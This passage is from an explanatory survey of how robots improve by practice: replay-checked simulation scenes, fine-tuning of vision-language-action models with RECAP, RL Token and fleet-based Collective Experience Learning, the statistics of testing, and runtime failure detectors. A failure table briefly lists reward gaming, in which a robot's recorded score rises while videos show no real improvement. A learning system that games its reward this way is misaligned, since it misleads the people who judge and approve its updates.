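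To check the simulated scene, the computer replays the recorded motor commands in it. If the real gripper lifted the apple but the simulated one misses it, something in the simulation is wrong, such as the height of the table. The computer also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the recording.

Another agent then improves a control program by running it in the scene, finding the earliest step that failed and rewriting the code. A new version replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often on a separate set of object positions. The process took two to eight rounds and 100 to 320 simulated attempts per task. When the agent received only the overall result of each attempt, without information about individual steps, its programs had success rates of 12% on one task and 0% on another after eight rounds, compared with 100% and 98% for the full method.

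The team tested eight tabletop tasks. In simulation, the finished programs succeeded 97% of the time on new object positions, compared with 27% for programs that an agent wrote without practice. Three other robots that had received no demonstration also practised in the same scenes. The programs for all four robots then ran on real hardware without changes.

| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on real hardware |
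|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, which received the demonstrations | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Two-armed Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1, four tasks only | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

The results for the first three robots are strong evidence that one demonstration can be enough to build a useful practice scene. However, the tasks involved rigid objects and hinged or sliding parts, and the method doesn't yet handle cloth or throwing.

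### Failures that simulation removes, hides and adds

Practising in simulation avoids most of the broken parts, worn fingers and manual resets, but not all of them if the simulator itself needs real data. VLAW's two rounds required 500 real attempts, and Dai and colleagues list safer data collection as future work.

A simulation doesn't reveal failures whose causes it leaves out. The G1's simulated lower body was fixed in place. On the real robot, the balance controller shifts the body whenever the arms move, and the programs didn't compensate for this. A wrong measurement can also hide a failure. Sun and colleagues deliberately lowered a simulated table by 2 centimetres before an agent practised stacking cups. The first version of the program happened to release the cups at the right height for that table and succeeded 98% of the time, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. In the correct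 scene, the final program succeeded in at most 20% of attempts, compared with 96% for a program developed there.

The replay check detected every lowered table and 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a working program. It can't detect a wrong mass or friction, because these errors hardly change the replay. Varying mass and friction during practice helped with one task, passing a mug from one hand to the other. Success with a mug three times as heavy as expected rose from 10% to 100%, but success with a drawer three times as heavy stayed at 0%.

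Simulation also adds failures that training on a real robot would not. A simulated robot can gain energy from a rounding error, learn from a success that never happened, or walk on its knees to prepare for a load it will never carry.

A team can estimate how much its simulator misses by recreating each real trial in it. Sun and colleagues did this for two of their robots, and the simulated and real results matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. The LIFT2 figure is better evidence that the simulator is accurate, because predicting success every time would have been right in only 76% of trials on that robot, compared with 91% on the xTrainer.

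## Improving pretrained robots and fleets from their own attempts

A robot can gain some skill before its first real attempt by practising in simulation or by starting from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network already trained on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the cloth", and outputs movements.

A robot needs some starting skill because it has little to learn from if it never succeeds, and success is rare on long tasks. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robots to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes ten steps. A robot that got each step right half the time would pack about one phone in 1,000 attempts, or one every 68 hours at four minutes per attempt, including the reset. The team further trained a VLA called $\pi_0$ on demonstrations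 of the task. The resulting model packed 2 phones in 120 attempts, or about one every four hours. On four other tasks, the same method succeeded in 16% to 65% of attempts, which gave the robots plenty of successes to learn from.

### What copying people can't fix

More demonstrations might raise these rates, but the people who steer the robots make mistakes too. Six operators did the five tasks by remote control and succeeded 81% of the time on average. On phone packing, the best two each succeeded 19 times out of 20, and the worst succeeded 5 times.

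Demonstrations also don't show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes. Yu and colleagues therefore had people watch the robots and take over when something went wrong, then trained the policy on what the people did. This raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%, about the same as the operators' own rate.

Corrections also have limits. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, point out that taking over in the middle of an attempt is disruptive, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtler things such as overall speed. If a robot is slightly too slow throughout, there is no particular moment when a person would step in.

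Plain imitation also gives good and bad movements the same weight. If a demonstrator fumbled a sleeve twice before folding it, the policy learns the fumbles along with the fold, because nothing in its training indicates that the fumbles wasted time.

### RECAP, step by step

The company Physical Intelligence had trained a VLA called $\pi_{0.6}$ on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. Amin and colleagues at the company developed RECAP, a method that estimates whether each recorded movement went better or worse than expected, then trains the policy with that estimate as an extra input. They call the resulting model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$.

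First, the robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. Every step earns a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. The total reward for a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took.

Next, a smaller network learns a value function $V(o)$, which predicts the remaining reward from the robot's current observation $o$. If success is certain, the remaining reward is minus the number of steps left. The network learns from the recorded results of whole attempts rather than from its own estimates, so it avoids the overestimates that can spread through Q-learning. But it predicts how well the people and earlier policies in the recordings would do from that point, which may be worse than the robot could do.

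The computer then calculates an advantage for each movement:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

The robot receives 50 commands a second, so an advantage measured over 50 steps covers one second. Suppose the value function predicts success in 1,000 steps. If it predicts success in 950 steps one second later, the robot progressed as expected and the advantage is 0. If it predicts 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made two seconds of progress in one. If the robot has dropped the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,050, the advantage is −100.

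A movement counts as positive if its advantage is above a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own recordings passed. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, only about 10% passed. All corrections by people count as positive, because the team assumed that experts always correct well.

Finally, the policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. On the real task, the robot always runs with the positive label. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

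$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stands for the mixture of behaviour in the recordings. Suppose that in the recordings, the robot lifts a shirt by the hem 80% of the time and by the shoulders 20%. Lifting by the hem counts as positive 30% of the time and lifting by the shoulders 90%, so 42% of all lifts are positive. The new policy then lifts by the shoulders 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.42 = 43% of the time.

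A robot doesn't learn a movement that never occurs in the recordings, however good that movement would be. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots don't explore much and rely on randomness in the policy and people's corrections to find new solutions.

The team can repeat this cycle. Each round uses all the data collected so far and starts again from the pretrained model, which helps keep the policy from drifting over many rounds.

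### Results for $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$

The team tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 per round, none with corrections | Throughput up by half after two rounds |
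| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | 600 per round, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

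Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Most of the gain in throughput must come from speed. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% halves the failures, but if attempts take as long as before, the robot completes only 12.5% more tasks per hour. To double its throughput, it would also have to work almost 1.8 times as fast. On the boxes, throughput fell after the first round before it doubled.

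In longer runs, the robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. These runs are encouraging, but the paper gives no failure counts for them.

The team also tried to remove one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this worked without any corrections from people. But the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections among the data collected for this test, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

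Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same data, using the task of folding T-shirts and shorts. The first method, which gives more weight to movements with a high advantage and largely ignores the rest, reached a reasonable success rate but folded slowly. The second was a version of PPO, a widely used on-policy method. It remained stable only with very small updates and gave poor results. RECAP had by far the highest throughput of the three, though one task isn't enough to rank the methods in general.

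The method still takes a lot of human work. People had to label each of the 843 espresso attempts and reset the scene afterward. The attempts would have taken about 47 hours if each had run to the 200-second limit.

### Training a small add-on

Retraining an entire VLA is too slow for practice that should pay off within a few hours. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, instead freeze the VLA and train a small actor and critic alongside it. An extra network first learns to compress the VLA's internal signals into a short list of numbers, the RL token, which has to contain enough information to reconstruct those signals. The actor receives the token, readings of the robot's position and the movement that the VLA proposes, and outputs an edited movement. Its training maximises

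$$Q(x, a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the token and position readings, $a$ is the edited movement and $\tilde a$ is the VLA's proposal. A larger $\beta$ keeps the edits smaller. An actor could settle for copying the proposal, so the team hides it in a random share of the training examples.

The add-on practises only the hardest few seconds of a task, such as putting the tip of a screwdriver on a small screw, and the VLA does the rest. The team trained it for 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. Half of its Ethernet cable insertions were faster than the fastest demonstration. It had learned to press on the connector and wiggle it slightly, which none of the demonstrators had done.

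The actor chooses ten commands at a time, enough for a fifth of a second of movement. A ten-second insertion therefore takes 50 decisions instead of 500, so information about the final reward has to pass back through fewer steps. Two methods that choose each command separately, one of them HIL-SERL, failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues group HIL-SERL with RL-100, a 2025 system. Both can learn within hours, but they train much smaller models and give up the VLA's ability to generalise.

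RL Token makes the most sense when one short, precise movement causes most of the failures. If failures occur throughout a task that lasts several minutes, as with laundry, retraining the whole model with RECAP is probably worth the extra effort.

### Sixteen robots with one policy

RECAP produced a separate policy for each kind of task, mostly with three or four robots collecting the data. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for eight tasks on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Some tasks, such as restocking groceries, required the robot to recognise many different items. Others, such as brewing gongfu tea, mixing cocktails and making fruit juice, took three to five minutes.

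The robots send their attempts to a shared store. A central computer trains the policy on a mixture of these attempts and older recordings, and sends new versions back while the robots keep working. RECAP, by contrast, collects a whole batch of attempts before it retrains. After practice that typically lasted a few hours, the shared policy averaged 95% success, with the largest gains on the long tasks.

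Recordings from a fleet vary widely. In similar situations, the same movement may fail on nine robots and work on the tenth, and averaging the results would make it look almost worthless. Wang and colleagues therefore train their value function to predict the whole range of possible results, so that rare but repeatable successes still count. People could also take over during practice, so not all the useful data came from the robots alone.

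### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

Yu and colleagues asked whether a fleet could keep improving once people stopped supplying demonstrations and corrections. The team, from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, calls its approach Collective Experience Learning. It starts from the policy already trained on both. After that, people only label each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watch for safety problems.

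The team uses each failure, such as the lid toppling over as the robot tries to close the phone box, to find the most relevant successes and train the policy on those. Training on all of the policy's successes would be simpler, but most of the training would go to steps that the robot already does well.

1. The program takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end of the failed attempt. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show the robot after the mistake.
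2. It searches the stored successes from the whole fleet for the stretches that look most similar. A stretch can last up to twice as long as the clip of the failure and still match.
3. It keeps the ten best matches, each from a different attempt, and adds a second before and after each one.
4. The policy trains more often on the movements in those stretches, which in this case probably show lids going on properly.

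The policy never copies the failed movements. Each one-second piece $i$ of a stored success has a weight, which determines how often the policy trains on it. After each search, the weight becomes

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_i^{\text{old}} + m_i$$

where $m_i$ adds up how much of the piece lies inside the stretches just found. A new piece starts at 0.5. If it lies wholly inside one of them, its weight rises to 1.44, and otherwise it falls to 0.44. A piece that matches every failure approaches a weight of 8.3, while one that never matches again fades towards zero.

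Searching only the end of a failed attempt is probably a weakness. If the lid won't close because the robot put the manual in crookedly a minute earlier, the policy will train on closing the lid and not on placing the manual. The method also copies slow successes as readily as fast ones, whereas RECAP favours speed.

The team tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had taken no part in collecting the training data.

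| Task | Demonstrations only | After corrections | After fleet practice | Robots in fleet | People by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in a vase | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Plug in a charger and put away the phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Screw together part of a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
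| Pack a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 80.7% |

These are excellent results, especially on robots that the policies had never controlled during training. Phone packing has ten steps, so raising its success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% means raising the average success rate per step from about 97.7% to 99.8%. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because they were steering robot arms remotely, not using their own hands. One of the six operators also lowered the human average for phone packing considerably, while the other five succeeded 85% of the time.

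The method depends heavily on its settings. In a phone-packing test with 16 robots, the full version reached 86.7%. When the team turned off the search and trained equally on all successes, the policy reached only 64.2%, worse than where it started. Without the extra second on either side of each match, it reached 57.5%. Four of the six altered versions performed worse than the starting policy.

Yu and colleagues also prove that training on successes improves a policy, but only for a single, very small update using fresh successes from the current policy. The proof doesn't contradict the 64.2% result, because the policy in that experiment trained for hours on a store that also contained older successes.

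### When the fleet is too small

The table gives success rates in percent for fleets of different sizes. Each robot practised for the same length of time.

| Task | Start | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3 | | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | | | |
| T-shirt | 85.8 | | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | | | |
| Charger | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | | | |
| Stool | 81.7 | | | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | | |
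| Phone packing | 79.2 | | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

With eight robots, practice made the policy worse at assembling the stool and packing the phone. The smallest fleet ended up worse than the starting policy on all five tasks, though by only two or three trials for the flowers and the T-shirt. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not record enough different successes to match its failures. Forgetting could also contribute, because the store contains only the fleet's own recent successes, not the earlier demonstrations or corrections.

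The last row doesn't show that a company needs 96 robots, because a larger fleet also collects more attempts in the same time and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Sixteen robots practising for six times as long might have done just as well. The gains also shrink as the fleet grows, from seven fewer failures in 120 trials between 16 and 32 robots to three fewer between 32 and 64. There were four fewer between 64 and 96, which could partly be luck.

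The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because Yu and colleagues tested reduced versions of them. Collective Experience Learning averaged 97.3% success after fleet practice, compared with 85.8% for RECAP and 85.0% for RL Token. But RECAP got only one round, with a simpler value function and a policy that hadn't seen the positive and negative labels during pretraining. RL Token got about 30 to 100 practice attempts per task, far fewer than the 400 to 1,000 that Xu and colleagues used. Even so, it reached 85.0% on phone packing after about 40 attempts on one robot, while a person supplied about 40% of the movements. Collective Experience Learning needed 16 robots to reach 86.7%. RL Token looks like the better choice for a team with one robot and a skilled operator.

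### A day with 96 robots

The largest training run took just under seven hours, not counting an hour's break for lunch. The fleet made 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and people had to label every attempt and reset the scene.

On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break. Faults account for about one of the 31 idle robots, so most of the others were probably waiting for a label or a reset. The method frees people from steering the robots, but their remaining work still grows with the fleet. Automatic resets like ENPIRE's might help, but they would first have to be made to work for a box containing five objects.

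The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computer or network problem, nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two with a robot that wasn't ready to start. An individual robot had a fault only about once every 22 hours of operation, but in the fleet of 96, something failed every 22 minutes on average, counting faults that began together as one. In one case, a shared computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes, and none of them returned before the run ended.

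If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, the losses would have been large. Suppose each of $N$ robots causes a stoppage at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and restarting everything takes $t$ hours. The share of time left for practice is

$$\frac{1}{1 + N\lambda t}$$

If every fault stopped the whole fleet for a ten-minute restart, 96 robots would practise 68% of the time and 1,024 robots 17%, at the measured rate of 0.0288 faults per robot per hour. The team's system restarts only the affected robot, and faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's time. Robots also don't wait for each other between attempts. When the team replayed the day's records on a computer as if every robot had to finish an attempt before the next update, the fleet collected a third as many attempts.

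A robot restarted while the others continue may act on an outdated command, which is a less obvious hazard. The policy runs on remote servers, so each robot sends them its camera images and waits for a command. Suppose a robot's control program crashes while its arm is above the box, and the command for that situation arrives after the program has restarted and a person has reset the scene. The command is a change in joint positions, so the arm would make the movement from the wrong starting position.

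A stale command could also corrupt the training data by pairing a movement with the wrong picture, and neither problem would trigger an error message. The system therefore gives each control program a unique ID and attaches it to every request and reply, so a restarted program discards any reply meant for the one it replaced. The paper presents stale commands as a danger the system blocks and does not report that one moved a robot during the run.

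### What changes when robots share a policy

The main advantage of sharing is that one robot's experience can help all the others, but it also keeps a policy from adapting too closely to one machine. When Yu and colleagues collected corrections for the charger task on a single robot, the policy succeeded in only 1 of 120 trials on the two test robots. With corrections from four robots, it succeeded in 59% of trials. The four robots also supplied more data, but the single robot's corrections had made the policy much worse than one trained only on demonstrations, which succeeded in 16% of trials. The team suspects that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

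A fleet also reveals rare problems sooner. If a failure happens once in 1,000 attempts, a single robot that takes four minutes per attempt would encounter it about every 67 hours, while the fleet, at 24 attempts a minute, would encounter it about every 42 minutes.

By then, however, every robot may be running the policy that causes it. If each robot learned its own policy, a bad update would affect only one machine. With a shared policy, an update that lowered success from 98% to 90% would take this fleet from one failure every two minutes to more than two a minute. Adding robots at the same site doesn't protect against failures on objects none of them has seen, such as an unfamiliar type of phone box.

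Wrong labels can spread in the same way, and searching for successes that resemble failures could make this worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts fail because the lid isn't fully closed, and people label two of them as successes. Those two are only 0.25% of the stored successes, but when another lid fails to close, they may be two of the ten closest matches. The policy would then train more often on the mistake it was supposed to correct. Yu and colleagues don't report how often people mislabelled attempts.

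Robots running the same policy can perform very differently because their joints, cameras and workstations aren't identical. During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs.

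## Testing a self-taught robot and approving its updates

The evidence someone needs before relying on a self-taught robot depends on whether they want to predict its next movement, how often it will succeed in conditions like those of the test, or the worst it could do in untested conditions.

The robot's next movement is the easiest to predict, provided the robot has stopped learning. An engineer can give a copy of the policy the same camera picture and read the command it outputs. Many current policies use random numbers to generate a movement, so the copy needs the same numbers. This method can't predict the movements that follow, because they depend on later pictures, which depend on how the object slides or tips.

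Predicting a robot's success rate requires trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the rate as an average over a stated range of environments, including the objects, lighting, table texture and starting positions. A success rate of, for example, 98% for folding T-shirts is incomplete without a description of the kinds of shirt and how they lay at the start.

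A robot's success rate is almost useless for predicting its worst behaviour in untested conditions. A robot that has folded 1,000 shirts correctly may still swing its arm hard when a cat jumps onto the table. The useful evidence is about limits outside the policy, such as a fence, a force limit or a safety filter whose assumptions someone has checked. These limits hold whatever the network does, but they cover only the hazards their designers thought of.

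### How much a test can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in $k$ of $n$ trials, and let $\hat p = k/n$. The two ends of the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

and if many teams calculated such intervals from their own trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The best phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which gives an interval of 94.1% to 99.5%. A factory packing 1,000 phones a day should therefore expect somewhere between 5 and 59 failures a day, even if its conditions match the test exactly.

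Most tests are much smaller. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, papers on many-fingered hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), the confidence interval for the success rate is 49% to 94% after eight successes in ten trials, and 72% to 100% after ten. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

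A robot that never fails during testing can still have a surprisingly high failure rate. If its failure rate is $p$, its chance of completing $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a test without failures makes only rates above about $3/n$ implausible. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 250 successes in a row on one task, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%.

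| Successes without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Testing time at four minutes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 250 | 1.2% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 hours |

Long tasks need very reliable steps. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 independent steps only $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. To complete all 20 in 98% of attempts, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent. An early mistake can make later steps harder, while a robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again can do better than the formula predicts.

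Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a pancake task on which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). If nothing else is known about the policies, there is still roughly a one in nine chance that the second is better. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials.

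To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 98% to 90%, a team needs about 135 trials of each version. For a drop from 98% to 97%, it needs about 3,800 of each. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for detecting differences smaller than ten percentage points. Even 100 can be too few, because near a 50% success rate, a team running 100 trials of each policy would detect a true ten-point difference only about 30% of the time.

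A team can save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but it can't repeat an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first significant result, because each repeat is another chance to get one by luck. Sequential tests correct for this. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes one, called STEP, that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures. Scoring partial progress can save even more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a case where it took 80 trials to establish a difference from successes and failures, but 18 with a continuous score.

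### Why a test can flatter a robot

The formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions that matter. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) reports that RL-100 succeeded 250 times in a row in just over two hours. The lighting, the robot's wear and the people in the room probably changed little in that time, so the run is weak evidence about other days and places. When Lei and colleagues changed the surroundings or the physics of the task without retraining, the success rate was about 90%.

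*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes an extreme case, a simulated factory in which the robot does one job after another without resets. If it knocks over a crate during the third job, the next ten jobs may fail as a result. Those ten failures would have one cause, so a team should count whole runs instead of jobs, or use statistics that account for the link between failures.

The same applies to objects. If a robot grasps five new mugs 100 times each, that makes 500 trials, but the sample size for judging how well it handles unfamiliar mugs is closer to five. Testers can also raise or lower the score by choosing easier or harder objects. The grasping policy that QT-Opt produced succeeded 96% of the time on its full set of test objects. *Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) tested the policy on six of the harder ones, and it succeeded 86% of the time.

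Testing on the robot that did the practising is misleading because the policy may depend on that robot's exact camera angle, joint friction or workstation. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a policy trained only on demonstrations assembled part of a stool in 63.3% of trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. After further training on corrections from a single robot, it succeeded in 2 of 120 trials (1.7%) on the same two robots. The team didn't test on the training robot, so the difference in performance is unknown, but the policy could easily have looked fine there.

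Two held-out robots are also a small sample. One version of the charger policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one robot and 28 of 60 on the other, though both robots were the same model. The 94.1% to 99.5% interval for phone packing therefore applies only to further trials on those two robots, and a third robot's success rate might fall outside it.

### How a finished policy fails

A policy that has passed its tests can fail later if the robot's surroundings or hardware change, or if an update damages the policy.

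Julian and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used. When they glued a checkerboard pattern to the bottom of the bin, success fell from 86% to 50%, because the robot often tried to grasp the edges of the squares. Success fell to 32% with a bright halogen lamp shining across the bin, and to 49% with transparent bottles. Plain backgrounds of other colours and ordinary household lamps made no difference, and the robot picked up labelled drink bottles 98% of the time. A team that tested only these milder changes would have wrongly concluded that the policy was robust to lighting.

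The same experiments also tested changes to the robot. Moving the gripper 5 centimetres sideways did not lower the success rate, but moving it 10 centimetres cut the rate to 43%. A gripper that was 1 centimetre longer, and also narrower and stiffer, cut it to 75%. These sudden changes approximate hardware drift, which usually takes weeks. Slow wear may be harder to spot because performance drops little from one day to the next.

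Errors that build up over a long task can hide how much a robot has learned. A team at the Toyota Research Institute tested robots on several long tasks in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A policy trained only on demonstrations of setting a breakfast table never finished in 50 trials. A success rate of zero doesn't show how far each attempt got, so the team also had people record which milestones each one reached. A policy trained first on hundreds of other tasks got further and sometimes set the whole table.

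Forgetting happens when training on new tasks overwrites what the network learned for old ones. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot averaged a 90.8% success rate on ten tasks. After training on new tasks alone, it reached 93% on those, but its average on the original ten fell to 16.6%, with six at 0%. Adding recordings of the policy's own earlier runs to the training data reduced the forgetting.

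Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting when a model trained on one real-world task after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) claims the opposite in its title. The disagreement may partly be because some tests use closely related tasks, which the first paper argues makes forgetting look milder than it would be in practice. Finding out whether a particular robot has forgotten its old tasks requires testing it on them again.

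The table places these failures, and those of resets, exploration and the success signal, at the point in the trial loop where they arise.

| Point in the loop | Failure | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the scene | A failed reset goes unnoticed | A long run of similar failures, such as grasps in an empty bin |
| Resetting the scene | Practice covers only easy starting positions | High success in practice, low success from other positions |
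| Sensing the scene | Distribution shift | A sudden drop after a change of lighting, background or objects |
| Choosing an action | Too little exploration | Success levels off while the robot repeats one approach |
| Choosing an action | Dangerous exploration | More collisions, emergency stops and filter overrides |
| Moving | Hardware drift | One robot slowly gets worse while others with the same policy don't |
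| Moving | Errors build up over a long task | Most attempts fail in the later steps |
| Judging the result | False successes or reward gaming | The recorded score rises, but people watching the videos see no improvement |
| Updating the policy | Overestimated values | The robot succeeds much less often than its value function predicts |
| Updating the policy | Fitting one robot's quirks | Success on the training robot, failure on others of the same model |
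| Updating the policy | Forgetting | New tasks improve while old ones collapse |

Timing often narrows down the cause. If every robot gets worse within minutes of an update, the update is the most likely cause. If every robot at one site gets worse without an update, someone should check the lamps and the objects for changes. Neither rule is certain, because an update can go out on the same morning as a new batch of parts.

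### Detecting failure while the robot works

A failure detector monitors an attempt in progress so that the robot can stop or call for help. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which needs no examples of failure. A network learns what camera images and joint readings look like in successful demonstrations, then scores how unfamiliar each moment of a new attempt is. If a part slips out of the gripper, the score jumps. *SAFE* (2025) instead reads the internal signals of a VLA and learns from both successes and failures. Its developers tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data.

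Any such score needs a threshold, and many detectors set it by conformal prediction. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the robot first makes 19 successful runs, and the threshold is the highest score reached in any of them. If the robot then makes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The chance that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. This false-alarm rate holds for any kind of network and any score, even one that detects failures poorly.

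The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the robot might have made. Some sets give a threshold that is too low, and there is about a 14% chance of getting one that puts the true rate above 10%. A larger set makes this less likely.

More importantly, the calculation limits false alarms but not misses, because it uses no data from failures. A useless score that rises and falls at random would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would miss about 95% of the failures.

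Xu and colleagues report that their best scoring method in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. On the real robots, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate therefore averaged 26%. If a detector with that accuracy kept false alarms to 5%, it would miss 47% of failures. On a robot that succeeds 97% of the time, it would produce about 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones in 1,000 attempts. Such a detector is useful for prompting a person to look at a screen, but it isn't nearly good enough to be the only protection for something fragile.

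Conformal prediction also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) requires the old and new successful runs to be independent draws from one distribution. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that violate this assumption in practice, including changes in the surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

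In FAIL-Detect's real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using familiar towels, then had the robot wipe up a spill with a green towel or fold a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula. Most methods flagged most of these runs as failures, and some raised an alarm on nearly every success. The researchers point out that many of the successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm wasn't always unreasonable. Resetting the thresholds in the new conditions helped, but that requires successful runs there first. A policy update can cause the same problem, because the new version may move differently even when it succeeds.

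Speed matters too. FAIL-Detect's best score took about 0.04 seconds to calculate. An older method, which compares 256 predicted movements at every step, took 1.45 seconds and usually raised the alarm after a successful attempt would have finished.

### Frozen, periodically updated or always learning

The simplest way to keep test results valid is to stop the robot from learning after the test. Its policy is then frozen, so any new problems must come from something else, such as the lighting, the objects or the hardware. But a frozen policy can't adapt to those problems. The robot that grasped at the edges of the checkerboard's squares, for example, would have kept making that mistake.

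It recovered with further practice. Julian and colleagues trained a separate update for each change, using 25 to 800 new attempts mixed with the old data. The table gives each version's success rate over at least 50 trials.

| Change | Old policy | 25 attempts | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 50% | 67% | 48% | 71% | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| Bright lamp | 32% | 23% | 16% | 52% | 44% | 58% | 63% |
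| Longer gripper | 75% | 93% | 67% | 80% | 51% | 90% | 69% |
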